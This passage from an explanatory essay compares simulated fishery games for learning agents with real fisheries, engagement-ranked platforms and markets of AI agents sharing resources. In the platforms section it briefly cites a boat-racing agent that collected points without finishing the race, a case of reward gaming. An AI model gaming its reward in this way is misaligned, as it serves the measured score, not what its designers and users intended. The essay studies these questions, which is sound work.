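| Network that sees stock size and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

The standard precautionary rule, based on Canadian government guidance, stops fishing when the stock is low and gradually raises the share of the stock that can be caught as it recovers. When the goal was to maximise total catch, very different rules scored about the same, given how much results varied between runs. The rules optimised for a stable catch all took a fairly constant share of the stock, about 12 or 13 per cent a year.

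When the objective was trophy catch, the network given the average fish weight let young fish grow after an exceptionally good year for them, then caught up to about 75 per cent of the vulnerable fish in a short burst. This rule scored about 30 per cent more than any other. It was the best way found to meet the objective over 1,000 years, even though such a burst would look like reckless overfishing on a graph of yearly catches.

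The simulation assumes that anglers obey the manager and that the model of the fish is right. It also does not determine which objective Alberta should choose. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues say that defining such objectives usually involves consulting the people affected, which they did not do in their study. They also ask how future work might balance performance with justice, for example where Indigenous communities rotate their harvests.

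### Does better optimisation empty the sea?

The world's fish stocks are in mixed condition, although industrial fleets are much better at catching fish than the boats of a century ago. If the argument were right without exception, these fleets should have depleted nearly every stock they fish. The UN FAO's 2025 review of 2,570 stocks, summarised in Farming News' *FAO releases the most detailed global assessment of marine fish stocks*, classed 64.5 per cent as fished within biologically sustainable levels. These stocks supplied 77.2 per cent of the landed catch. MSC's *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026) gives a newer figure of 62.4 per cent for the share of sustainable stocks.

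The regional differences are much larger. The 2025 review classed 92.7 per cent of stocks in the Northeast Pacific as sustainably fished, according to Farming News. World Fishing gives 46 per cent for the Southeast Pacific and 35.1 per cent for the Mediterranean and Black Sea.

FAO credits effective management for the better results, but the comparison alone can't show how much management contributed, because regions also differ in their fish, their wealth and the number of countries involved. The Northeast Pacific is still a clear counterexample to the idea that capable fleets always ruin a shared stock. Over a third of stocks are overfished, so the danger is real, but skill doesn't automatically lead to depletion, since the manager of a walleye lake can use the same skill to conserve.

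### What the games leave out

The lake has a fixed number of boats, but in Gordon's account of open fisheries, new boats keep arriving as long as there is money to be made. New boats can undo restraint, because each boat gains less from holding back in a larger fleet. Removing boats is also expensive. The Solutions Journal describes a US programme that retired 91 trawlers with about \$10 million in federal money and a \$36 million loan, which those still fishing had to repay through taxes on their catch.

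The game leaves out several other features of real fisheries, as mackerel in the Northeast Atlantic show. In September 2026, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea recommended a catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for the following year. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reports that this was 102 per cent more than the council's previous recommendation, because the spawning stock had risen above a precautionary limit. Real fleets therefore face a safe limit that can double in a year, while the boats in the game know exactly how many fish are in the lake.

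NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) described the new recommendation as an 11 per cent cut. The two reports are compatible if countries had been catching far more than scientists advised. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) supports this reading. It puts Russia's self-declared 2026 quota at 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5 per cent of the total allowable catch. That implies a total of about 300,000 tonnes, whereas scientists had advised about 174,000.

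The region's fishing nations responded by capping Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. They also barred their own vessels from refuelling or taking fish from boats that carry catches above the cap. In the game, no boat on the lake can set its own quota, dispute another boat's quota or refuse to sell fuel to a rival. Strong (2026) reports in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* that British fishers and processors welcomed scientists' higher catch advice but called for a wider international agreement.

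Agents in the lake game choose only how much to fish, but Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Matrix* that rules in long-lasting fisheries mainly govern where, when and how people fish. Games with maps, such as the apple game, are closer to real fisheries because agents can divide up territory.

Defenders of simple models can reply that these omissions are deliberate. On the simulated lake, changing only the reward decided whether five boats caught all the fish or kept fishing all year, whereas nobody can give two identical fishing nations different motives and compare the results. Hertz and colleagues also value simple games because different laboratories can repeat them exactly and compare people's choices with a calculated best strategy. Alongside experiments with people, they recommend richer simulations in which researchers can change one feature of the environment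 at a time.

The reply works for the claim that a reward can cause over-harvesting, but it doesn't show that a reward did so in a particular fishery, or how often this happens. Some of the results also depend on features with no obvious counterpart in society, such as the random actions in training that affected how much the team-reward boats caught.

### Platforms that optimise engagement

A platform that ranks posts by engagement promotes whatever keeps people clicking, watching or replying. This example fits the first two statements of the argument well if a program is trained on engagement and the company keeps the revenue, but it fits least well on the shared stock.

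Users' trust in online platforms resembles a fish stock more closely than users' time does. An hour spent on one platform is unavailable to its rivals, but heavy use today doesn't leave fewer hours tomorrow. If misleading posts on one platform make people trust all platforms less, that platform keeps the extra engagement and shares the loss of trust with its rivals. For the analogy with the lake to hold, trust would also have to recover more slowly when it is low.

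If users blame only the platform that misled them, that platform bears the loss itself, which makes it more like Clark's sole owner. It might still exhaust their trust, but because it prefers immediate gains to later ones, not because it has rivals. Engagement may also be a poor measure of what users value. In that case, the closer parallel is the boat-racing agent that collected points without finishing the race.

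These explanations call for different remedies. Joint limits could help if platforms are depleting trust that they share, but they wouldn't fix a bad measure. A team reward wouldn't fix it either, because platforms rewarded for their combined engagement would have no more reason to care about harm to users than before. On the lake, the team reward counts the catches of the same agents that suffer from overfishing, whereas the platforms' score doesn't include users' welfare.

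### Markets of AI agents

Software agents that buy, sell and use services for their owners are a closer match to the fishery game, because their designers can give them a narrow goal. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes linked markets where such agents trade, and uses the term "permeability" for how much these markets and the human economy can affect each other. It argues that safeguards have to be in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant.

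The strength of the analogy depends on the resource. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that share a daily allowance for an online service. Each uses it freely, and all must stop when it runs out. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five agents request computing power from a server with a fixed capacity per round, and the server cuts everyone's allocation if they ask for too much. In both cases the supply returns in full, however much the agents took. Overuse can cause congestion, as on a busy road, but not the permanent collapse that ends the game on the lake.

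| Resource | Does one agent's use leave less for the others? | Does heavy use reduce later supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Fish on the lake | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated energy reserve | Yes | Yes |
| Daily service allowance | Yes, until the reset | No |
| Server with fixed capacity | Yes, during that round | No |
| Information that anyone can copy | No | No |

The energy reserve that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated is the closest parallel to the lake, but it is not yet known how many of the resources that AI agents share regrow this way.

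Congestion can still do serious harm, and better learners may make it worse. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studied agents that each decide whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and mixing different models each increased overload.

Agents can also underuse a shared resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had language-model agents choose between two simulated servers. One had recovered, but its status report still listed it as unavailable. Telling the agents that recovery was possible reduced missed deadlines. But with all five models tested, groups left capacity unused even after sharing evidence of what was available. These agents need to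 spread out between the servers, whereas on a full lake the best plan is for every boat to make the same request.

Computing power also differs from open water in that, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, its owners can exclude users and a few of them control most of the advanced supply. These owners can therefore meter each agent and enforce a quota far more easily than a government can count fish at sea, but they also decide who gets access. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents which conserve a shared resource quickly lose out to those that don't, so where no single owner is in charge, the limits have to bind everyone who uses the resource.
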